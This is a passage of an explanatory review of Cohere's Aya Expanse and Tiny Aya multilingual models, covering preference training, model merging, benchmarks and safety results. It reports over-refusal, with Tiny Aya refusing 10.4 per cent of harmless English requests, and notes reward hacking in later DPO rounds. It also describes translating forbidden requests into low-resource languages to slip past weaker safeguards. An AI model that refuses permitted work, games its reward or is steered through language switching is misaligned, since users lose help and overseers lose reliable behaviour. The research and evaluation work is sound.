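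The team then ran online DPO. The model generated several new answers to each prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the team trained the model on the resulting pairs. They repeated this with the updated model, for three rounds in total. Dang and colleagues found that further rounds added little and required retuning settings such as β. Extra rounds also sometimes led to reward hacking, another name for the over-optimisation suspected in the largest RLOO run of the July study.

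That study had found online training better than offline. The Aya Expanse team reports that offline training followed by online beat either alone, but gives no figures for the comparison. The recipe also relies heavily on reward models to choose the instruction-tuning answers, build the offline pairs and rank the online answers. If these models consistently overrate some kind of answer in, say, Persian, each of these stages reinforces the mistake.

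### Model merging

The team also merged models, both during instruction tuning and in each round of preference training. They tried several methods and settled on the simplest, weighted averaging, because it was the most consistent. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, write it as:

θ_merged = α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … + α_Nθ_N, where the α values add up to 1

Each θ is the full set of one model's parameters, and each α is the weight given to that model. Suppose a parameter is 0.40 in a model trained on Romance languages and 0.10 in one trained on Slavic languages. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the merged value is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. The same calculation applies to all 8 billion parameters. Merging this way makes sense only for models that started from the same base, because otherwise the same position in two models could have unrelated functions. Even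 with a shared base, useful changes can cancel out. If one model raises a parameter by 0.2 and the other lowers it by 0.2, an equal average leaves it unchanged from the base.

Merging works best when the models are each strong but different. Models trained on one language each would differ, but they would lose the benefit of cross-lingual transfer, so the team trained models on language families instead. They included English, Spanish and French in every group to make merging more reliable.

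The gains from merging were up to three times as large at 32B as at 8B. Dang and colleagues note that this agrees with other research on merging in large models, but they don't test why. The reason may be that a larger model has more room for separate changes that don't interfere with each other.

### Does merging beat mixing the data?

The obvious alternative is to train one model on all the data. Aakanksha and colleagues compared the two approaches using Aya 23 8B in six languages, aiming to make it both safer and more helpful. GPT-4 judged the models after DPO, and the table shows their win rates and changes in harmful answers relative to Aya 23.

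| Model | Change in harmful answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 15% safety data | −54.7% | 71.0% |
| One model, safety data only | −68.2% | 75.0% |
| Merged by weighted averaging | −48.6% | 75.0% |
| Merged by SLERP | −57.8% | 78.0% |
| Merged by TIES | −65.1% | 63.6% |
| Merged by DARE-TIES | −55.9% | 78.5% |

SLERP blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES discards small changes and resolves conflicts over whether a parameter should go up or down. DARE-TIES drops some changes at random before doing the same.

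Aakanksha and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing, and SLERP beat the 15 per cent mixture on both measures. But the mixture was a weak baseline. The model trained only on safety data was safer than every merged model and came within 3.5 points of the best win rate. Weighted averaging, the method used in Aya Expanse, made the model more helpful than the mixture but less safe. This matters because the Aya Expanse team lists safety tuning among its methods but reports no safety tests of the finished models.

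The same study also used TIES to merge six models, each trained in one language. The merged model beat a single model trained on all six languages, reducing harm by up to 6.6 per cent more and raising the win rate by up to 3.8 points. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models worked better, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general quality. This gives some support to grouping related languages, although merging fewer models may also have helped.

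Studies from 2026 report more mixed results. In *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging*, Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in five languages. Their best merged models matched joint training on summaries (0.836 against 0.835) and reasoning (0.800 against 0.795) but did worse at classifying sentiment (0.724 against 0.750). The clearest advantage was in updating a single language, where retraining only that language's model and merging again took 1.0 hour instead of 3.8. Plain linear merging, however, produced inconsistent and irrelevant output.

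Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, had more success with linear merging. They trained a base model on Basque text and merged it with an instruction-tuned Llama, which raised its average score on Basque tests from 49.3 to 58.4 without any Basque instructions. However, merging often made models worse at following instructions. For example, Qwen3 8B fell from 80.7 to 66.8 per cent on Spanish instructions after a linear merge. Another merging method avoided that loss in Qwen but not in Llama, and they conclude that no method is best in every case.

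Merging failed most seriously in translation. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, trained separate models to translate between English and four Indian languages, then merged them. For translation into English, the best merged model averaged 48.5 on chrF, a measure of overlap with reference translations, while a jointly trained model scored 41.6. For translation from English, the best merged model scored 23.7, barely above the untrained model's 22.9, while joint training reached 39.3. Training had changed the separate models' upper layers, which produce the output, in incompatible ways.

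This result doesn't necessarily count against Aya Expanse's recipe, even though Aya Expanse has to write in 23 languages. Its base models had already learned all 23 in pretraining, and all the groups in the merge had three languages in common. Gain and colleagues had trained each of their models on millions of sentence pairs in a single translation direction, which probably made them differ much more from one another.

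Kreutzer's later work favours mixing training data over merging models for at least one purpose. She is a senior and corresponding author of *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), by Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, which tries to make a model reason in the user's language instead of English. When the team merged models specialised for different regions, the merged model answered accurately but did all its reasoning in English, the one language the specialised models had in common. Training one model on mixed data gave the best balance between accuracy and reasoning in the right language. Merging can therefore combine models that already behave alike with little compute, but it can erase differences between languages that a developer wants to keep.

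### The results of December 2024

To test Aya Expanse, the team made m-ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from an existing benchmark and their machine translations into the other 22 languages. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows the 8B model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B at successive stages of the recipe.

| Stage | Win rate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 39.1% | |
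| Instruction tuning with data arbitrage | 48.2% | 9.1 |
| Merging | 53.3% | 5.1 |
| Offline and online preference training | 60.4% | 7.1 |

The total gain is 21.3 points, although Dang and colleagues report 20.3. They credit the first 9.1 points to data arbitrage, but Aya Expanse also used a newer base model than Aya 23, so some of that gain may have come from better pretraining. The later steps are easier to interpret because the base model stayed the same. However, merging continued during preference training, so the last 7.1 points can't be attributed to preference training alone.

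The 8B model also won 55.7 per cent of comparisons with Qwen 2.5 7B and 70.6 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. The 32B model won 54.0 per cent against Llama 3.1 70B and 51.8 per cent against Gemma 2 27B. These win rates are averages over 23 languages that Aya Expanse was designed for and its rivals mostly weren't. Llama 3.1 officially supports only seven of them, and Google made no multilingual claims for Gemma 2. The comparison is fair for a Persian speaker choosing a model, but it is weaker evidence of whose training methods were better.

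Tests with fixed answers gave a different ranking:

| Model | Global-MMLU (exam questions) | MGSM (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 53.7 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.8 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.6 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.5 | 63.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Aya Expanse 8B was the best of these models at translation and at mathematics, where it nearly doubled Aya 23's score of 36.6. But it trailed Qwen and Gemma by about nine points on exam questions, even though GPT-4o preferred its answers to theirs. On the same questions, the 32B model scored 66.9 and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 75.0. On INCLUDE, a set of local exam questions in 44 languages, the 8B model improved on Aya 23 by only 3.2 points. The recipe seems to have improved the way the model answers and works through problems much more than its factual knowledge, so Qwen might have been a better choice for a user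 who wanted facts.

The win rates also depended on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, gave Aya Expanse win rates up to 10 points higher than GPT-4o did. Against Gemma 2 9B the difference was 9.3 points, nearly as large as Aya Expanse's lead over 50%. Dang and colleagues sensibly reported the lower figures from GPT-4o. But they had no human raters for these comparisons, so it is unclear how far GPT-4o's judgments differed from those of speakers of the 23 languages.

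Win rates were higher still on the older Dolly prompts, reaching 83.9 per cent for the 8B model against Llama 3.1 8B and 89.9 per cent for the 32B model against Mixtral 8x22B. The 200 test prompts were held out of training, but the training data included very similar prompts from the same collection. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this as one reason for the higher scores. The m-ArenaHard results are therefore the better evidence.

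The claim that Aya Expanse set a new "state-of-the-art in multilingual performance" holds for translation and for how often its answers were preferred, among the open models tested in December 2024. It does not hold for exam-style knowledge questions. In mathematics it holds only among models of similar size, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 78.0 and Aya Expanse 32B scored 73.4. The claim is also out of date, since Qwen 2.5 alone has had two successors, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

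In a later outside study, *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) tested whether users get equally good answers in different languages. They asked five models, including both sizes of Aya Expanse, 20 everyday questions on subjects such as health and business in six languages. All five did best in English, and answers in Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili generally scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. Aya Expanse was weak in Swahili, which is not one of its 23 languages. The quality of its answers varied less across languages in the 32B model than in the 8B.

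The judge in this test was Command A, another Cohere model, which could have favoured Aya Expanse over its rivals. Such a bias matters less when comparing languages within one model. To check whether the judge scored text lower just for being in Hindi, Jain and Chopra also translated English answers into Hindi and Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, so the Hindi answers really were worse by the judge's standards.

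## Tiny Aya: a revised recipe and new ways of testing

Cohere Labs returned to covering many languages with its next text models after Aya Expanse. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for 70 languages, including Welsh and Wolof. Each model has 3.35 billion parameters, less than half as many as the smaller Aya Expanse model. Kreutzer is second to last of the 26 authors and one of three corresponding authors, a more prominent credit than on any earlier release. The report cites two 2025 papers that she helped lead, one on safety across languages and one on how to test multilingual models.

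### Why a language gap is a safety gap

In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025), Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues argue that a model that handles a language badly will often be unsafe in it too. Kreutzer is one of the paper's five joint first authors. If a developer builds and tests safeguards mainly in English, a Swahili speaker may get a harmful answer without looking for one. Someone else may translate a forbidden English request into Swahili to exploit the weaker safeguards, so the gap is a risk for English speakers as well. As evidence, the paper cites Shen and colleagues, who found in 2024 that GPT-4 gave more harmful answers and followed instructions less well in languages with little digital text.

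Peppin and colleagues expect the gap to widen if nobody acts. Developers increasingly train models on other models' answers and test them with LLM judges, and both practices work best in languages that models already handle well. The main international safety efforts, such as the commitments that 16 companies signed in Seoul in 2024, don't explicitly or prominently address language.

The paper recommends funding open test sets, both translated ones that allow comparison between languages and local ones that can cover harms outsiders would miss. It also calls for long-term annotation work in endangered languages and more computing power for researchers in regions that lack it. Finally, it recommends that developers report which languages each model supports and how well it performs in each. Such reporting is probably the cheapest of these measures, and it would help governments decide which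 languages to test a model in.

### Lessons from machine translation

*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues, 2025) examines the tests used to evaluate multilingual models. Kreutzer is first and corresponding author, and the paper applies lessons from her original field, machine translation, where researchers have spent decades working out which comparisons to trust. Several of the experiments used Aya Expanse 8B and give reasons to doubt some of its published results.

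To measure the effect of translating prompts, the team took prompts that speakers of five languages had written for the Aya project, machine-translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o compare Aya Expanse 8B with Gemma 2 9B on both versions. Aya Expanse led by 18 percentage points on the original prompts and by 32 after Aya Expanse 32B had translated them. With Google Translate, the most accurate of the four translators, the lead grew by only 2 points. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya Expanse handles clumsy prompts better because its training data contained so many. Its main win rates in 2024 came from machine-translated prompts, so they were probably too high.

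Another experiment examined sample size. On the 500 m-ArenaHard prompts, Aya Expanse 8B led Qwen 2.5 7B by an average of 49 points, but the results ranged from a 93-point lead in Hebrew to a 21-point deficit in English. A few prompts were enough to establish a difference in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. The Aya Expanse report gave a win rate of 55.7 per cent for the same two models, which implies a much smaller average lead unless over a third of the comparisons were ties. In the four languages that the team examined more closely, results also varied by kind of prompt, with Qwen doing better on long prompts and on mathematics and puzzles.

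Changing the wording of the instructions could reverse the ranking of two models. On German exam questions, Aya Expanse 8B scored 48.9 per cent with one wording and Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.2. With another wording, Aya Expanse fell to 42.4 and Llama rose to 51.1.

Finally, the team compared four LLM judges with human votes in 18 languages, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges averaged between 0.20 and 0.28. GPT-4o did best overall but was the best judge in only six languages, and Cohere's Command A was best in another six.

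Kreutzer and colleagues recommend using prompts written in the target language, testing whether differences are statistically significant, and reporting results by language. They also want researchers to study where models fail and to publish their prompts and outputs.

### A new base model and fused answers

The Tiny Aya team trained a new base model on 6 trillion tokens. They also built a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that has seen little Khmer, for example, cuts Khmer into many small pieces, which makes the model slower and costlier to use. To avoid this, the team gave each language i the following share of the tokenizer's training text:

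wᵢ = (dᵢ · bᵢ) / Σₙ (dₙ · bₙ)

Here d is the language's weight in the available data, and b is a weight for its group, the languages that share its family and script. If one language has 90 per cent of the data and a group weight of 0.2, and another has 10 per cent and a group weight of 0.8, the second language's share rises from 10 per cent to 0.08 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 31 per cent. In most scripts, the finished tokenizer needed the fewest or nearly the fewest tokens per character of the four tokenizers the team compared.

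For instruction tuning, the team again relied heavily on machine translation, but chose the better of two translators for each language. They also had models rewrite some translated prompts to remove translationese and add local references.

The bigger change was in how they produced the answers. Data arbitrage, as used for Aya Expanse, selects one teacher's answer to each prompt and discards the rest. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, proposed combining the answers instead. Kreutzer is the last of the four authors, with the label "Principal senior advisor". Their method, fusion, can be written as:

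y* = F(x, Y)

Here x is the prompt, Y is the set of teachers' answers and F is the "fusor", a strong language model that reads all the answers and writes a new one, y*. Suppose one teacher gives the right month for pruning a fig tree and another explains which branches to cut. Selection would keep only one of these points, but the fusor can include both.

The five teachers answered between 40.5 and 48.9 per cent of the geography test questions correctly. Selection scored 49.8 per cent and fusion 58.6. The fusor, Command A, was the weakest of the five teachers, so its own knowledge did not limit the result.

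The benefit was smaller after another model was trained on the answers. A 111-billion-parameter student won 46.3 per cent of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash after training on fused answers, and 43.8 per cent after training on selected ones. A 7-billion-parameter student improved at translation but not at open-ended answers, which is a reason for caution about Tiny Aya, an even smaller model. Results in mathematics were mixed, and the fusor had a slight bias towards the answers presented first. Khairi and colleagues warn that selection may be safer for languages with little data, although fusion helped in Swahili, which Command A doesn't officially support.

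The Tiny Aya team used fusion for part of the training data, with Command A, DeepSeek-V3 and Google's Gemma 3 27B as teachers and Command A as the fusor.

### Less preference training and a new approach to merging

Aya Expanse went through one offline and three online rounds of preference training. Tiny Aya Global, the general version of the new model, had only a light phase of preference training, which taught it its name and the languages it supports while keeping it safe. Salamanca and colleagues kept this phase light to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which further training erases abilities a model already has, and to make the model easier for others to adapt. This makes sense for a small model that others will build on, but it probably lowered the quality of its answers somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues later added offline DPO and improved Tiny Aya's answers in most of the languages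 they tested.

The team also made three regional versions: Earth for Africa and West Asia, Fire for South Asia, and Water for Europe and the Asia-Pacific. Regional training improved a model's performance in local languages but could make it less safe and less consistent at following instructions. The team merged each regional model with the global one to limit these problems.

Aya Expanse had used weighted averaging for all its merges. Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026), in *SimMerge*, a paper that Kreutzer did not co-write, found that no single method was best. In 240 merges of two models, weighted averaging did best 96 times, SLERP 88 times and TIES 56 times. Trying every method is expensive, so they trained a small neural network to predict which would work. It looks at how similar the two models' parameters are, and how similarly the models respond to a few sample texts. They then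 measured how much of a specialist model's advantage survived the merge:

gap closed = (merged score − other model's score) / (specialist's score − other model's score)

For example, if the specialist scores 80, the other model 60 and the merged model 73, the merge has closed 13 of the 20 points between them, or 65 per cent of the gap. SimMerge closed 65 per cent on average, compared with 41.8 per cent for the best fixed method. On multilingual tasks it closed only 46.9 per cent, so the merged models lost more than half of the specialist's advantage.

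The Tiny Aya team used SimMerge as a guide, then merged each regional model by all three methods at several strengths, tested the results and kept the best. Bolton and colleagues had designed SimMerge to avoid this kind of search, but the search was manageable with only three regional models.

### From win rates to rubric scores

Salamanca and colleagues also stopped using win rates to guide development. They give the example of Welsh, in which early versions of Tiny Aya already won over 90 per cent of comparisons with Gemma3-4B simply because they could write Welsh. That figure raised the average win rate, but the developers couldn't tell from it whether the Welsh answers were good or how they compared with the English ones. Win rates are also unstable, since a small change of style can turn a loss into a win. They are hard to interpret too, because a judge may give most weight to grammar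 in one comparison and to facts in the next.

GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency. The team averaged the four scores and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with scores of 6, 5, 7 and 4 averages 5.5, which becomes 0.75 if 1 converts to 0 and 7 to 1.

This solves the Welsh problem, because each answer now has its own score. But an answer that is completely wrong but otherwise perfect, with scores of 1, 7, 7 and 7, also averages 5.5. The scores also still depend on an LLM judge, and the team used machine-translated prompts for the open-ended tests, contrary to the first recommendation in *Déjà Vu*. Salamanca and colleagues acknowledge both limits and treat the scores as a rough guide.

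### Strengths and weaknesses

The table compares Tiny Aya Global with three models of similar size. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B came out a few weeks after Tiny Aya, and the team added it to the report later.

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly prompts, 66 languages (rubric score) | 86.9 | 77.6 | 67.3 | 81.1 |
| m-ArenaHard, 66 languages (rubric score) | 67.4 | 65.8 | 70.1 | 76.7 |
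| School mathematics, 35 languages | 52.8 | 55.4 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| School mathematics, African languages only | 39.2 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 20.9 |
| Translation from English (Flores, chrF) | 43.5 | 38.9 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| Global MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| Safe answers, average of 10 languages | 91.1 | 88.7 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| Safe answers, worst language | 87.0 | 79.9 | 1.6 | 53.7 |
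| Harmless English requests refused (lower is better) | 10.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Tiny Aya's clearest advantage is in languages that its rivals handle badly. It solved more than twice as many mathematics problems in African languages as Gemma3-4B, using translations checked by native speakers, but still got about three in five wrong. It was also the best of these models at translation, beating Gemma3-4B in 46 of 55 languages on a second test (41 by another count in the same report). The regional versions improved translation further, by 5.5 chrF points in South Asia but only 1.7 in Africa.

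Tiny Aya's main weakness, as with Aya Expanse, is knowledge. It scored about ten points below Qwen3.5-4B on Global MMLU and nearly twelve points below on INCLUDE's local exam questions.

The claim that Tiny Aya performs evenly across languages holds better for writing than for knowledge. On the Dolly prompts, the standard deviation of its scores across languages was 6.2 points, compared with 24.9 for Gemma3-4B. On Global MMLU, its scores varied slightly more than Gemma's, at 7.3 points against 6.6. In a test of social norms, at least one version of Tiny Aya beat Gemma3-4B in 39 of 75 countries, just over half, even though having several versions gave it more chances to win.

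The safety results need the most care, because Tiny Aya was trained on answers from the model that graded it. Command A fused the training answers, with instructions to write only safe and helpful ones, and also judged which answers were safe in MultiJail, the test behind the two safety rows in the table. This could easily explain Tiny Aya's average lead of 2.4 points over Gemma3-4B, though probably not its 25-point lead over Ministral-3-3B, which scored 66.2. The worst-language figures can also mislead. Qwen3-4B's problem in Swahili was mostly incompetence, since 91 per cent of its answers were invalid and only 7 per cent were unsafe.

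Tiny Aya refused more harmless English requests than its rivals, but the share of unsafe ones it failed to refuse was only 15.5 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for Gemma3-4B. The regional versions were less safe than the global one, even after merging. Earth, the version for African languages, gave safe answers 77.5 per cent of the time in its worst language.

### An outside test of balance

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests models' grammar in 101 languages without an LLM judge. Each of the 121,305 items is a pair of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". In the main version of the test, a model passes an item if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

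Tiny Aya Global scored 93.2 per cent in the seven languages with the most web text, 85.1 in the next group, 71.2 in the third and 61.8 in the 36 languages with the least. Chen and Jumelet conclude that Tiny Aya "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages", despite its developers' claims of more equal support.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differ. Salamanca and colleagues mostly tested languages that Tiny Aya supports, while Chen and Jumelet's lowest group includes Abkhaz and Gothic, which it doesn't support. Chen and Jumelet also mainly compare Tiny Aya with models of 8 to 35 billion parameters. Tiny Aya Global's skew isn't unusual among these models: the gap between its top and bottom language groups is 31.4 points, compared with an average of 32.0 for the instruction-tuned models.

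Still, the results weaken the claim that Tiny Aya is balanced across languages. The third group includes Welsh and Gujarati, which Tiny Aya supports, yet its average for that group is 22 points below its average for the top group. GPT-4.1's fluency scores may miss grammatical mistakes of this kind, which would make Tiny Aya's writing look more even than it is. The grammar test doesn't measure whether an answer is useful. Overall, the results suggest that Tiny Aya works better in its smaller languages than most models of its size do, but is still much weaker in them than in English or Spanish.

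### Expedition Tiny Aya

Tiny Aya is small enough to run on a phone. With its parameters stored at lower precision, it takes up 2.14 gigabytes and generates about 32 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro. The lower precision reduces its score on the Dolly prompts by 1.4 points, and the drop tends to be larger in languages with less web text.

Shortly after the release, Cohere started Expedition Tiny Aya, a programme where its researchers mentored outside teams working with the model. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) describes the results. Kreutzer mentored Tiny Facade, a six-person project that turns requests in dozens of languages into structured commands that other software can carry out, such as setting an alarm. It runs entirely on the device, and the team built tools for using it in Android apps.

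A separate team, mentored by Charlie Chen, studied safety when users mix languages, dialects or scripts in one conversation, as many bilingual people do. They found that safety tests could give markedly different results for mixed prompts than for prompts in a single language, though Cohere gives no figures for the difference. Tiny Aya's score of 91.1 per cent on MultiJail, which tests one language at a time, may therefore not hold for people who switch between Hindi and English in the same sentence.

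Another team, mentored by Daniel D'souza, looked for signs that unsafe behaviour learned in one language can spread to others. They found internal patterns linked to such behaviour that seemed to carry over between languages, though the strength of this transfer varied widely between language pairs.
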